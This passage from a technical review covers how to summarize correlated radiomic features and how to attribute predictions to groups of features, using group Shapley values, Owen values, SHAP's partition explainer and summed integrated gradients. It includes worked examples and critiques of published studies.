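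The other summaries combine all the features in the cluster. The cluster mean is the average of the standardized features, after the analyst reverses the sign of any that correlate negatively with the rest. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those whose squared weights add up to 1. A factor score estimates the hidden property in the one-factor model, so it gives more weight to features with little noise. The weight of feature $i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i/(1-\lambda_i^2)$, so a feature with a loading of 0.95 gets more than four times the weight of one with a loading of 0.8.

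If all $m$ features in a cluster have the same correlation $\rho$ with each other, the mean, the first component and the factor score are identical except for scale. The variance of the first component is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, $1+(m-1)\rho$, and the total variance of the standardized features is $m$. The first component therefore keeps a share

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

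of the cluster's variance. A representative explains all of its own variance but only $\rho^2$ of each other feature's, so $\rho^2$ replaces $\rho$ in the formula. For five features, the results are:

| Summary of five features | Variance kept, $\rho=0.9$ | Variance kept, $\rho=0.6$ | Correlation with hidden property, $\rho=0.9$ | Correlation with hidden property, $\rho=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
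| Mean or first component | 92% | 68% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| One representative | 85% | 49% | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The mean follows the hidden property more closely than a single feature does because the noise in the separate features partly cancels. Faletto and Bien (2022) show in *Cluster Stability Selection* that a suitably weighted average of several noisy copies also predicts an outcome better than any single copy. The advantage shrinks if the features share their errors, as size features do when a reader draws the tumour's outline too large.

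### Pipelines that keep one feature per cluster

Perniciano, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *ReSHAPe*, computed 285 features for each image in three public collections: 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,856 chest X-rays of children and 17,092 pictures of blood cells. When two features had an absolute Spearman correlation of at least 0.7, they kept the less skewed one, reasoning that long tails give a few patients too much influence. This left 55 to 70 features. They then trained a classifier, removed the feature with the lowest average absolute Shapley value, and repeated this until 25 remained.

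Accuracy mostly stayed close to its original level. On the ultrasounds, a random forest's F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.89 with all the features to 0.91 with 25. On the X-rays, it stayed at 0.96. The ultrasound test set had only about 156 images, so the 0.02 difference means little. The largest drop was for a linear classifier on the blood cells, from 0.94 to 0.88. Its score had already fallen to 0.89 after the correlation filter, so most of the loss came from discarding features that the filter treated as redundant.

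Filtering first also made the Shapley step faster. For one type of tree model on the X-rays, the time fell from 5.4 hours to 38 minutes. However, a threshold of 0.7 is low for finding near-copies, because two features with that correlation share only about half the variance of their ranks. Features that remain after filtering can have correlations just below 0.7, so retraining may still move some credit between them. Perniciano and colleagues leave a stability analysis to future work.

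Overlap can also come from inputs outside the clusters. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics—Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification*, used filters and clustering to reduce 386 kidney-tumour features to 73, as in *Beyond Gate Weights*. Their best model combined the 73 features with a neural network's summary of the scan. To explain it, they shuffled each feature five times and measured the loss of accuracy. Texture and brightness features ranked highest. But the network's summary may contain some of the same information as the 73 features. A feature such as tumour size could then score low because the model can also get size from the summary.

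### Factor scores as inputs

Peeters, Übelhör and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Prediction with Radiomics Data*, object that collapsing clusters often discards more information than necessary and may still leave strongly collinear inputs. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Remove just enough features that no pair has a correlation above 0.95, then shrink the remaining correlations towards zero. The shrunken matrix is $(1-\theta)R+\theta I$, where $R$ is the correlation matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and cross-validation sets $\theta$. This makes the matrix usable even when features outnumber patients.
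2. Fit a model in which each feature is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus its own noise, and rotate the factors so that each feature depends mainly on a few of them.
3. Calculate every patient's score on each factor.
4. Use the scores as inputs to an ordinary regression or survival model.

In MRI scans of throat cancer, the first step reduced 89 features to 51, and seven factors summarized those 51. In PET scans of head-and-neck cancer, it reduced 432 features to 124, and eight factors summarized those. Peeters and colleagues judged the survival predictions by the Brier score, a mean squared error for probabilities. On 56 throat cancer patients from another hospital, the factor model scored 0.154, compared with 0.156 for the best alternative and 0.168 for a prediction that ignored the features. For the PET data, the corresponding cross-validated scores were 0.108, 0.112 and 0.130.

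These gains over the alternatives are small. The factor model's clearer advantage was that its performance dropped less on new patients. In the throat cancer data, its error rose from 0.129 in training to 0.154 in validation, while a random survival forest's error rose from 0.089 to 0.159.

Factors can be harder to explain than clusters, because one feature may contribute to several factors. *Outcome prediction of head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, which applies the method to MRI scans, roughly interprets one factor as 3D geometry and another as "gray level mix", which is harder to understand. The seven factors account for 77% of the variation in the throat cancer features. In *Predictive value of quantitative 18F-FDG-PET radiomics analysis*, eight factors keep 80% of the covariation among 124 features. The model cannot use the remaining variation, even if that variation predicts survival.

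Larger comparisons do not show a general advantage for combined inputs. *Benchmarking feature projection methods in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2025) compared methods that combine features with methods that keep original ones on 50 datasets. On average, principal component analysis did worse than every method that kept original features. The average difference between the best method of each kind on each dataset was negligible. However, the components came from the full set of features, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about components computed within clusters. Combined inputs also require computing most of the original features for every new patient, including those that reproduce poorly.

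### What the name of a representative suggests

Naming only the feature that represents a cluster can make an explanation look more specific than the data allow. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Radiomics for Improved Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Prognostication* sorted 120 features into six clusters and kept the feature in each that had the highest mutual information with tumour recurrence. Maximum 2D diameter was the most important radiomic feature in the final model, ranking behind age and lymph node status. The study concludes that tumour size may deserve a place in staging this cancer. It also suggests that earlier studies may have overlooked size because several correlated features represented it.

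That conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis about size in general, but the result does not show that diameter matters more than volume. Only 11 of the 147 training patients had a recurrence within two years, too few to choose reliably between nearly identical features.

The choice of representative can be close to random even in larger samples. Faletto and Bien prove for a simple setting that the lasso is about equally likely to select either of two equally good copies. They also simulated 200 cases with ten copies of an important hidden variable. Across repeated fits to half the data, the lasso selected each copy so rarely that many weaker features ranked higher. They solve this by counting how often the lasso selects at least one feature from the cluster.

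Predictive accuracy may not show which feature to keep either. Perniciano and colleagues also tried keeping the feature with the highest mutual information with the outcome instead of the least skewed one. This improved the result in eight of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, worsened it in six and made no difference in one.

A feature's name can be misleading even before clustering. *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction* (Becker, Neidert and colleagues, 2026), a brain tumour study, reports a correlation of 0.999 between the tumour's surface area and a texture feature called grey-level non-uniformity. The study's settings had reduced most scans to one or two grey levels, which left almost no texture to measure. If a filter had kept this feature and dropped surface area, an effect of tumour size would have looked like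 an effect of texture.

Counting the important features of each type can mislead in a similar way. *Modality-level attribution and redundancy-aware radiomics for MRI-based differentiation* describes a ranking and correlation filter that left 439 features, very few of them shape features. So few remained partly because shape features correlate strongly with each other, so the low count doesn't show that shape matters little. It is safer to label each input with its cluster and list all the features in that cluster, including the discarded ones.

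### Signals that disappear within a cluster

A summary can keep nearly all of a cluster's variance and still lose the part that predicts the outcome. Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, derive the exact loss for a linear response. If the features in a cluster have weights $\beta_j$ with average $\bar\beta$, all their correlations equal $\rho$, and the cluster is independent of the others, replacing it with its mean leaves

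$$(1-\rho)\sum_j(\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2$$

of the response's variance unexplained. The loss is small if the correlation is high and the weights are similar. The mean's coefficient in the new model is the sum of the old weights, so weights of opposite sign can cancel.

For example, suppose volume and surface area have a correlation of 0.97, and a patient's risk equals standardized surface area minus standardized volume, a rough measure of how irregular the tumour is. The mean of the two features keeps 98.5% of their variance but is uncorrelated with their difference, so it explains none of the variation in risk. Volume alone explains 1.5%, while a model with both features could predict the risk exactly. Replacing a cluster with one input can also lose the information that a suppressor adds.

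If irregularity is only a small part of the total risk, the loss may be too small to notice in the model's overall accuracy. An analyst can check for it one cluster at a time by adding the differences between the cluster's features to the smaller model and testing whether predictions improve on new patients.

Clusters found with a nonlinear measure are harder to replace with one input. If such a measure groups a standard normal feature $x$ with $x^2$, no weighted sum can keep more than half of their variance, because the two are uncorrelated. The analyst can use a representative instead, but it has to be $x$, because $x$ determines $x^2$. The new model also has to be nonlinear, since a linear model of $x$ cannot reproduce an effect of $x^2$. If a cluster contains two independent signs and their product, the analyst has to keep two of the three, because no single one determines the others.

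### Choosing representatives by the outcome

Reid and Tibshirani (2015), in *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes*, keep the feature in each cluster that correlates most strongly with the outcome. Ordinary significance tests are not valid for this feature because it was selected using the same data, so they use tests that account for the selection. No correction is needed if neither the clustering nor the choice of representative uses the outcome.

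Estimates of accuracy have a similar problem. Cross-validation repeatedly holds out some patients, trains the model on the others and tests it on those held out. If the analyst has already used every patient's outcome to choose features, the test patients have influenced the model. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) found that this mistake raised the best area under the curve by 0.02 to 0.15 across ten radiomics datasets. Selection by mutual information was among the methods with the largest bias. When Becker and colleagues predicted death within a year in 60 patients, the area fell from 0.816 to 0.593 once they repeated the selection within each training set.

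Both studies selected from all the features. Choosing between nearly identical features in a tight cluster probably causes less bias, because they lead to similar predictions. The risk is greater if the clusters are loose or if the analyst also uses the outcome to choose clusters. The nasopharyngeal study and Perniciano and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting features using only training data. Liang and colleagues defined their 73 features using the whole internal cohort, including test patients. The filters they describe don't use the diagnosis, so the bias is probably small, but repeating the filtering within the training data would remove the doubt.

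### When to refit

An explanation of the smaller model cannot replace an explanation of the original one. If a hospital uses a model with 285 features, the scores from a 25-feature version do not show how the hospital's model reached its prediction, even if both are equally accurate overall. The two models may disagree, for example, about a patient whose tumour has an unusually large surface area for its volume. Unusual patients are often the ones whose predictions need explaining.

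Refitting is the right choice when the model is not yet final and the smaller version predicts new patients about as well as the full one. Doctors can then use the smaller model, so its attributions describe the predictions they see. A smaller set of features can even predict better. When Becker and colleagues used only 42 shape features instead of the full set of 1,284, the area under the curve for death within a year rose from 0.593 to 0.763, although faulty texture settings had weakened the full set.

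To compare the two versions fairly, an analyst should repeat the clustering, choice of representatives and fitting within each training set, then compare predictions for individual patients as well as average accuracy. If the smaller model does worse, or the original is already in use, the analyst can keep all the features and give each cluster a joint score.

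## Shapley values for groups of features

An analyst can score whole groups of features without refitting the model by treating each group as a single unit in the Shapley calculation. The calculation adds the groups in random order and credits each one with the resulting change in the prediction. Because the model keeps all its inputs, the scores describe the predictions that doctors already see. A common shortcut is to compute ordinary Shapley values for the features and add them up within each group. The two methods agree for simple models, but interactions or dependence between groups can make them rank the groups differently.

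### Groups as players

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, divide the features into groups that do not overlap and put the groups into Shapley's formula in place of the features. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of $g$ groups, the score of group $A$ is

$$\phi_A=\sum_{T\subseteq \mathcal{P}\setminus\{A\}}\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{A\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is the set of groups that arrived before $A$, $|T|$ is the number of groups, not features, in $T$, and $v(T)$ is the value function given every feature in those groups. Shapley's conditions still hold, with groups in place of features. For example, the group scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

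In the earlier example, volume and surface area form a size group, and texture is a group by itself. The patient's values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Under the marginal rule, adding the size group raises the prediction by $2\times1.5=3$ in model A and by $1.5+1.5=3$ in model B, so size scores 3 and texture scores 2 in both models. The model with weights of 12, −10 and 1 gives the same scores, because $18-15=3$. Size also scores 3 under the conditional rule, and it would still score 3 if the group contained ten near-copies.

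Grouping also removes the impossible pairs of volume and surface area, though not unrealistic pairs of size and texture. Merging groups removes more of these artificial pairs and never adds new ones, but it makes the explanation less detailed. With a single group, the only score left is the prediction minus the average prediction.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that if the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give every group the same score, so the analyst does not have to choose between them. Under independence, knowing the values in one group does not change the distribution of the others, so the missing groups have the same distribution under both rules. Radiomic groups are rarely independent, and the two rules' scores diverge as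 the dependence grows, as they do for single features.

### What grouping saves in computing time

The sum for one score has $2^{d-1}$ terms with $d$ features and $2^{g-1}$ terms with $g$ groups. Sorting 50 features into five groups therefore reduces the number of terms by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car insurance model with 23 features, which they sort into three groups for personal information, driving record and car. This reduces the number of terms from about 4.2 million to four. For conditional scores, grouping also leaves far fewer conditional distributions to estimate.

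Grouping only near-copies reduces the computation less, since it usually leaves many groups. Noortman and colleagues found 35 clusters at a cutoff of 0.9, which leave 17 billion terms per score, and 15 clusters at 0.7, which leave 16,384. With more than about 20 groups, software has to sample orderings of the groups, as it does for single features.

For tree models, summing feature scores can even be faster than computing group scores directly, because SHAP's TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to score every feature quickly. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which explains a house-price model with eight features, TreeSHAP took 0.35 seconds for 99 houses, compared with 10 seconds for a general exact method. However, *iAdditive* (2026), which groups highly correlated features and considers only some combinations of them, reports substantially shorter running times than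 TreeSHAP. Even where summing is faster, it is useful only if the sums are close to the group scores.

### When summed scores equal group scores

Jullum and colleagues prove that summed and group scores are equal under two conditions. The model must be additive across groups, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions $f_A(x_A)$, one for each group, though features may interact freely within a group. The groups must also be independent of each other. Each group's score is then simply

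$$\phi_A=f_A(x_A)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_A(X_A)\bigr].$$

The proof uses the conditional value function. With the marginal value function, additivity is enough without independence, because knowing the features in one group never changes the expected value of another group's function. The marginal half of a similar proof by Miroshnikov and colleagues doesn't use independence either. An analyst can therefore sum a linear model's marginal Shapley values within each cluster to get the exact group scores, however strongly the clusters are correlated.

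When features interact across groups, a group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values. Suppose $f=x_1x_2x_3$, all three inputs equal 1, and the value function replaces missing features with a baseline of 0. The output stays at 0 until the last feature is added, so that feature gets all the credit. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the sums for groups {1, 2} and {3} are 2/3 and 1/3. If features 1 and 2 are always added together, each group is last in half of the orders, so the group Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2.

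A general rule follows from breaking the value function into pieces. Let $m(T)$ be the part of the prediction that appears only once every feature in the set $T$ is present, beyond what smaller sets already contribute. Shapley's formula shares each piece equally among the features in $T$. If $|T\cap A|$ is the number of those features that belong to group $A$, and $k(T)$ is the number of groups that $T$ draws on, then

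$$\phi_A^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{T}\frac{|T\cap A|}{|T|}\,m(T),\qquad \phi_A^{\text{group}}=\sum_{T:\,T\cap A\neq\varnothing}\frac{1}{k(T)}\,m(T).$$

Summing the Shapley values of a group's features splits each piece of the prediction equally among the features in it, while the group formula splits it equally among the groups those features belong to. The two methods agree when a piece involves only one group, or one feature from each of two groups. They disagree when a piece involves two features from one group and one from another, as in the product of three features, where summing gives the first group two thirds of the piece and the group formula gives it half.

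The better split depends on what the features are. If features 1 and 2 are two measurements of tumour size, the product depends equally on size and texture, so an equal split is easier to defend. Counting each feature separately would mean that a software package could raise the score for size just by measuring it in more ways. If the features are separate risk factors that the analyst grouped for display, counting each one is reasonable.

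Summed scores can also change on retraining when group scores do not. Let volume and surface area be exact copies and texture be independent of them, with all three standardized. The models $x_{\text{vol}}^2\,x_{\text{tex}}$ and $x_{\text{vol}}\,x_{\text{surf}}\,x_{\text{tex}}$ then make the same prediction for every real patient. For a patient with a size of 2 and a texture of 1, both predict 4. The marginal scores are:

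| Model | Summed: size, texture | Group: size, texture |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{vol}}^2\,x_{\text{tex}}$ | 1.50, 2.50 | 1.50, 2.50 |
| $x_{\text{vol}}\,x_{\text{surf}}\,x_{\text{tex}}$ | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.50, 2.50 |

The summed scores rank texture first for one model and size first for the other. They differ because the summed calculation still varies volume and surface area separately, so it evaluates the second model on tumours that do not exist. The group calculation keeps volume and surface area together, and because size and texture are independent, it uses only combinations that could occur.

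### Simulations with correlated groups

Jullum and colleagues measured how much group scores and summed scores differ when the conditions of their theorem fail. They simulated ten normally distributed features in which every pair had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features into either three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs. One set of models had linear terms and either no interactions, products of features from the same group, or products of features from different groups. A second set replaced the linear terms with cosines and each product $ab$ with $ab+ab^2+a^2b$. For 100 cases per model, they computed the average absolute difference between the group and summed scores, using the true conditional distributions.

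Correlation alone broke the agreement, even in the linear model without interactions. The difference grew with the correlation and was larger for three groups than for five. Another experiment varied only the correlation between groups, keeping the correlation within groups at 0.87. The difference stayed small as long as the groups were only weakly correlated with each other, so strong correlation within a group does not by itself make the difference large.

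Correlation between groups causes the difference. Suppose a model returns texture and ignores size, but size and texture have a correlation of 0.6 and both equal 1. Under the conditional rule, a single size feature gets 0.6 when it arrives before texture, because it makes a high texture likely. This happens in half the orders, so size scores 0.3. With two exact copies of size, at least one precedes texture in two-thirds of the orders, so their summed score is 0.4. With ten copies it is 0.55. The group score is 0.3 in every case.

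Products across groups did not increase the difference in the linear models. This matches the formulas for the pieces, since each product involves only two features. But in the cosine models, Jullum and colleagues found a large difference for interactions across groups even when all the features were independent. These interactions can't make the two definitions differ, because they also involve only two features at a time and both methods split them in half. The difference probably comes from sampling error, since they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws and terms such as $ab^2$ occasionally take extreme values.

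### Clusters or groups from domain knowledge

Group scores depend on how the analyst divides the features. In the product of three features, $x_3$ scores 1/3 when every feature is its own group and 1/2 when features 1 and 2 are grouped together, for the same model and patient. For this reason, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. An analyst testing stability under retraining should therefore fix the groups first. If the analyst repeats the clustering for each training run, a change in the scores may come from the groups instead of the model.

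Naudot and colleagues also point out that a high score is ambiguous. The group score is the same whether several features in the group each matter or the features matter only in combination.

In a shorter companion paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping features by practical meaning, arguing that clusters of dependent features have none and are difficult to learn from. Their largest example uses the activity of 22,283 genes in 127 people, 85 of whom have an inflammatory bowel disease. They kept the 6,965 genes that belong to 50 published gene sets and fitted a lasso model, which used 45 genes from 23 of the sets. They computed conditional scores for those 23 sets by sampling 5,000 combinations.

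Groups based on natural categories, such as gene sets, are easy to name, but they may not stop credit from being split between correlated features. If two strongly correlated genes belong to different sets, retraining the model can still move credit from one set to the other. A similar problem arises in radiomics, where shape and texture are natural categories but many texture features depend on volume, a shape feature. An analyst can start from the natural categories, check the correlations between them, and merge or redraw the most correlated ones. *Shapley Sets* (2023) instead derives the groups from interactions in the model.

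### Dividing a group's score among its features

Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, show which features within a group matter by dividing each group's score among its features without changing the total. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that they are ordinary Shapley values computed using only the orders in which each group's features are added consecutively.

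In the product of three features, four of the six orders keep features 1 and 2 together: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 is last in two of these four orders, and features 1 and 2 are each last in one. The Owen values are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the first two sum to the group score of 1/2.

A related method, the two-step Shapley value, is cheaper because it reuses the group scores. It first gives each feature its Shapley value in a game played only within its group, then divides whatever is left of the group's score equally. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that it also preserves the group totals. However, it can credit features that do nothing, as the model $x_1x_3$ shows:

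| Scores for features 1, 2 and 3 | $f=x_1x_2x_3$ | $f=x_1x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

Dividing a group's score among its features brings back the instability that grouping removed. Under the marginal rule, the Owen values for volume and surface area are 3 and 0 in model A and 1.5 and 1.5 in model B, as before. To compute them, the analyst must again combine one patient's volume with another's surface area. Marginal Owen values help show how a particular model uses the features in a group, but only the group total is likely to stay stable when the model is retrained. The conditional Owen values are 1.5 for each feature in both models.

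### Cluster trees in the SHAP library

SHAP's partition explainer applies the same idea to a whole cluster tree. It starts with the two branches at the top and treats them as the only two players. Then it divides each branch's score between the two smaller branches below it, and so on down to single features. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, who use such trees to explain image classifiers, write the calculation as a recursion. If a branch $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and feature $i$ is in $T_1$, then

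$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1),$$

where $Q$ is the set of features already present. Each split thus averages two situations, one with the neighbouring branch present and one with it absent.

Each split on the path to a feature doubles the number of situations to evaluate. A balanced tree with 256 features is only eight splits deep, and the total work for balanced trees grows with the square of the number of features. The saving disappears if the tree is a long chain in which features join one at a time, as often happens with single linkage.

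The explainer can also stop early when it reaches a limit on the number of model evaluations. According to Rashid and colleagues, it then divides the score of an unsplit cluster equally among its features. With a low limit, volume and surface area could each score 1.5 for model A, although the model ignores surface area. Equal scores within a cluster may therefore mean only that the calculation stopped before splitting it. An older version of the documentation, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, calls this equal division potentially undesirable for tabular data, though it works well for neighbouring parts of an image or a text.

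The tree affects the scores of whole clusters too. According to SHAP's documentation, the explainer always gives a group of correlated features the credit it would have had as a group. This credit is straightforward to define for the two branches at the top, but the scores of clusters lower down depend on how the tree joins them. Suppose a prediction is the product of three clusters' contributions, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. Each cluster's group Shapley value is 1/3, but if the tree joins the first two clusters before adding the third, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The top joins usually reflect the weakest correlations, so a small change in the data can rearrange them and change the ranking.

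A newer tool in the library, the coalition explainer, avoids this by accepting any nested grouping. If the analyst supplies one level of clusters with the features directly below them, it computes ordinary Owen values, and the values in each cluster add up to that cluster's group Shapley value. The California demonstration applies this to house prices, with latitude and longitude in a location group.

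By default, SHAP fills in missing features from at most 100 background cases and computes marginal scores. It also builds the tree with a correlation distance of $1-r$, so a radiomics analyst would usually do better to supply a tree built from $1-|r|$.

### Summing before taking absolute values

To rank groups over a whole dataset, an analyst has to combine scores from many patients. Averaging the signed scores doesn't work, because marginal scores average to zero over the patients. The usual solution is to average absolute values, but the result depends on whether the analyst adds the scores within a group before or after taking absolute values. In the model $f=11x_1-10x_2$, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies and both equal 1.5 for one patient. Their scores are 16.5 and −15. Adding first gives the pair a score of 1.5, which is its actual effect on the prediction. Taking absolute values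 first gives 31.5.

The error remains after averaging over patients. If the two features are exact copies with a standard normal distribution, the pair's average score is 0.8 when the analyst adds the scores first and 16.8 when the analyst takes absolute values first. Another training run might produce the equivalent model $f=x_1$, for which both orders give 0.8. Taking absolute values first therefore makes the pair's importance depend on how training divided the weight between the copies, which is the problem that grouping was meant to solve. Adding the scores within the group for each patient, then taking the absolute value, and then averaging over patients avoids this problem.

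Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026), in *The most important features in generalized additive models might be groups*, build this order into their definition. Their models are sums of curves, one for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. They define the importance of group $A$ over $n$ training cases as

$$I_A=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j\in A}f_j(x_{pj})\Bigr|.$$

Each curve averages zero, so if the model has no pair terms, this equals the average absolute value of the marginal group Shapley value. The analyst can compute it directly from the fitted curves, which Bosschieter and colleagues found about ten times faster than the usual way of computing group Shapley values.

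They tested the definition on a million simulated cases with two features, $x$ and $z$. When $z$ was a copy of $x$, the model split the signal evenly between them, and the pair was twice as important as either feature. When the target depended on whether $x$ exceeded $z$, the two curves had opposite signs. The pair was then slightly more important than either feature if the features were independent, and less important than either if they were strongly correlated.

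The result for strongly correlated features shows that a group can score lower than its own members and still contain all the useful information, since $x$ and $z$ were the model's only inputs and together determined every outcome. It therefore helps to report the sum of the members' absolute scores next to the group score. If the two are as far apart as 31.5 and 1.5, the analyst should look at the features separately.

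Bosschieter and colleagues also applied the method to a study of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents, with 154 features in nine groups. Five of the groups were more important than the best single feature, emotional stability. Only five features from the top group, life events and trauma, were among the 20 most important features, because the group's strongly correlated features split the credit. The method's ranking of the groups was closer to a ranking based on group Shapley values than to two rankings based on shuffling. All four rankings had the same top two groups, although a test did not reliably show which of the two was more important.

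*GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the opposite order. It averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over patients, then averages the results within each group. The pair would score 8.4 for the model $11x_1-10x_2$, but 0.4 for the equivalent model $x_1$. An unused copy also lowers the group's score, so the number of copies matters again.

These errors do less harm in GRASP because its purpose is to select features, not to explain a model. The group scores set the penalties in a new regression, so groups with high scores are more likely to be kept. On data from a US health survey, GRASP kept 23 features, compared with 44 for the lasso, and its selections were more stable (0.59 against 0.38 on a standard measure). Accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they formed the groups. Even a good selection of features would not show that the group scores are good explanations.

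### Two studies that clustered features and summed their scores

In *Explaining MRI radiomics-based detection of prostate cancer using clinical concepts*, Segre, Nketiah and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain a boosted-tree model in terms that radiologists use. The model estimates the risk of cancer at every point of a prostate scan from 137 features. They clustered the features on $1-|r|$, separately for three types of image, and obtained an intensity group and a heterogeneity group for each. A seventh group describes position in the prostate. For every point, they added the signed SHAP values within each group, then averaged these sums over the lesion.

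Intensity on the map of water diffusion contributed most to the lesions that the model correctly identified. Position was a primary factor in the false alarms, which gives the developers something specific to investigate. The researchers were right to add signed values before taking absolute values, but two of their other choices limit the results. First, they clustered each image type separately, so intensities on two kinds of diffusion image could not be grouped even if they were strongly correlated. Retraining the model could then shift credit between them. Second, they cut the three trees at heights of 7, 3 and 2. A distance of $1-|r|$ cannot exceed 1, so these heights do not translate into a minimum correlation within each group.

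Segre and colleagues do not state which value function they used. TreeSHAP can compute marginal scores or use the structure of the trees to approximate conditional ones. The choice matters for position because a conditional score could include credit for how tumours in that part of the prostate tend to look.

In *Machine learning for smell*, Fichtelmann and Westermayr (2026) predicted the odour strength of 2,393 molecules from 217 chemical descriptors, using the average of three models. They computed SHAP values with the training set as background, which makes the values marginal. They considered conditional values infeasible because the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Instead, they clustered the descriptors by correlation into 131 groups and added up the scores within each group. Groups related to polarity, molecular weight and shape ranked highest.

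They chose a correlation cutoff of 0.75 because it gave the highest silhouette score, 0.33. This score compares each descriptor's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and its maximum is 1. A score of 0.33 suggests that the groups are not well separated, but it is partly a result of the many small groups. With 217 descriptors in 131 groups, at least 45 groups must contain a single descriptor, and these count as 0 by convention.

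The larger concern is that, for the overall ranking, Fichtelmann and Westermayr took absolute SHAP values before adding them up within each group, so opposite contributions could not cancel. This favours large groups, and many chemical descriptors measure molecular weight and shape in overlapping ways. Their conclusion that polarity and size matter is still plausible, because a molecule has to evaporate and reach the receptors in the nose before anyone can smell it. Adding each molecule's signed values within each group before taking absolute values would show whether the ranking holds, without computing new SHAP values.

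## Gradient and permutation scores for groups

Group Shapley values can require many evaluations of the model for each patient. For neural networks, gradients take less computation, and an analyst can add them up within a group. To rank groups over a whole dataset, the analyst can also shuffle a group's columns together, or remove the group and retrain the model. These methods can give very different scores for the same group, largely because they measure different things.

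### Adding integrated gradients within a group

Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the patient's values $x$. Suppose the model is additive across groups, so that $f(x)=\sum_A f_A(x_A)$. The features in group $A$ then affect only $f_A$, and their scores add up to

$$\sum_{i\in A}\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\sum_{i\in A}(x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial f_A}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f_A\bigl(x'_A+\alpha(x_A-x'_A)\bigr)d\alpha=f_A(x_A)-f_A(x'_A).$$

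The second step applies the chain rule. The sum equals the change in the prediction when the whole group moves from its baseline to the patient's values. The calculation does not use the data distribution, so the result holds however strongly the features in the group depend on each other.

A single variable can move all of a group's features together from the baseline to the patient's values. By the chain rule, the integrated gradient of that variable equals the sum of the group's feature scores, even when groups interact. Scoring groups as units therefore always gives the same result as adding up the feature scores, which is not true of Shapley values.

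The sums therefore stay the same in a case where summed Shapley values changed. If volume and surface area are exact copies, the models $x_{\text{vol}}^2\,x_{\text{tex}}$ and $x_{\text{vol}}\,x_{\text{surf}}\,x_{\text{tex}}$ make the same predictions. For a patient with a size of 2 and a texture of 1, and a baseline of zero, the size group's total score is 2.67 and the texture score is 1.33 under both models. The two copies stay equal along the path from the baseline to the patient, so the path never reaches inputs on which the models differ.

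The way the method divides credit between interacting groups is harder to defend. Take $f=a^2b$ at $a=b=1$ with a baseline of zero. Along the path, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_a=\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_b=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13.$$

With the same baseline, the group Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present.

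Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that integrated gradients always splits the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. They consider this an advantage. The Shapley value gives both features in $x_1^{100}x_2$ equal credit, which they find unsophisticated.

But the exponent depends on how the software records a feature. If $a$ is a tumour's diameter and the software supplies $s=a^2$ instead, the same model becomes $sb$, and each input gets 1/2. A size group may well contain both the diameter and its square. Training could then produce either $a^2b$ or $sb$, which agree for every real tumour, but the group's score would be 2/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Summed integrated gradients are therefore stable for exact copies but not for nonlinearly related features. Group Shapley values with a fixed baseline avoid this problem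 because they use only the two ends of the path.

The group sums add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ only if every feature belongs to exactly one group. For other groupings, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) collects any leftover features in an extra group and rescales the sums to restore the total.

### Late payments and credit risk

In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) examine how such choices affect explanations in finance. They group features by domain knowledge instead of correlation, for example by putting together counts of payments late by different lengths of time.

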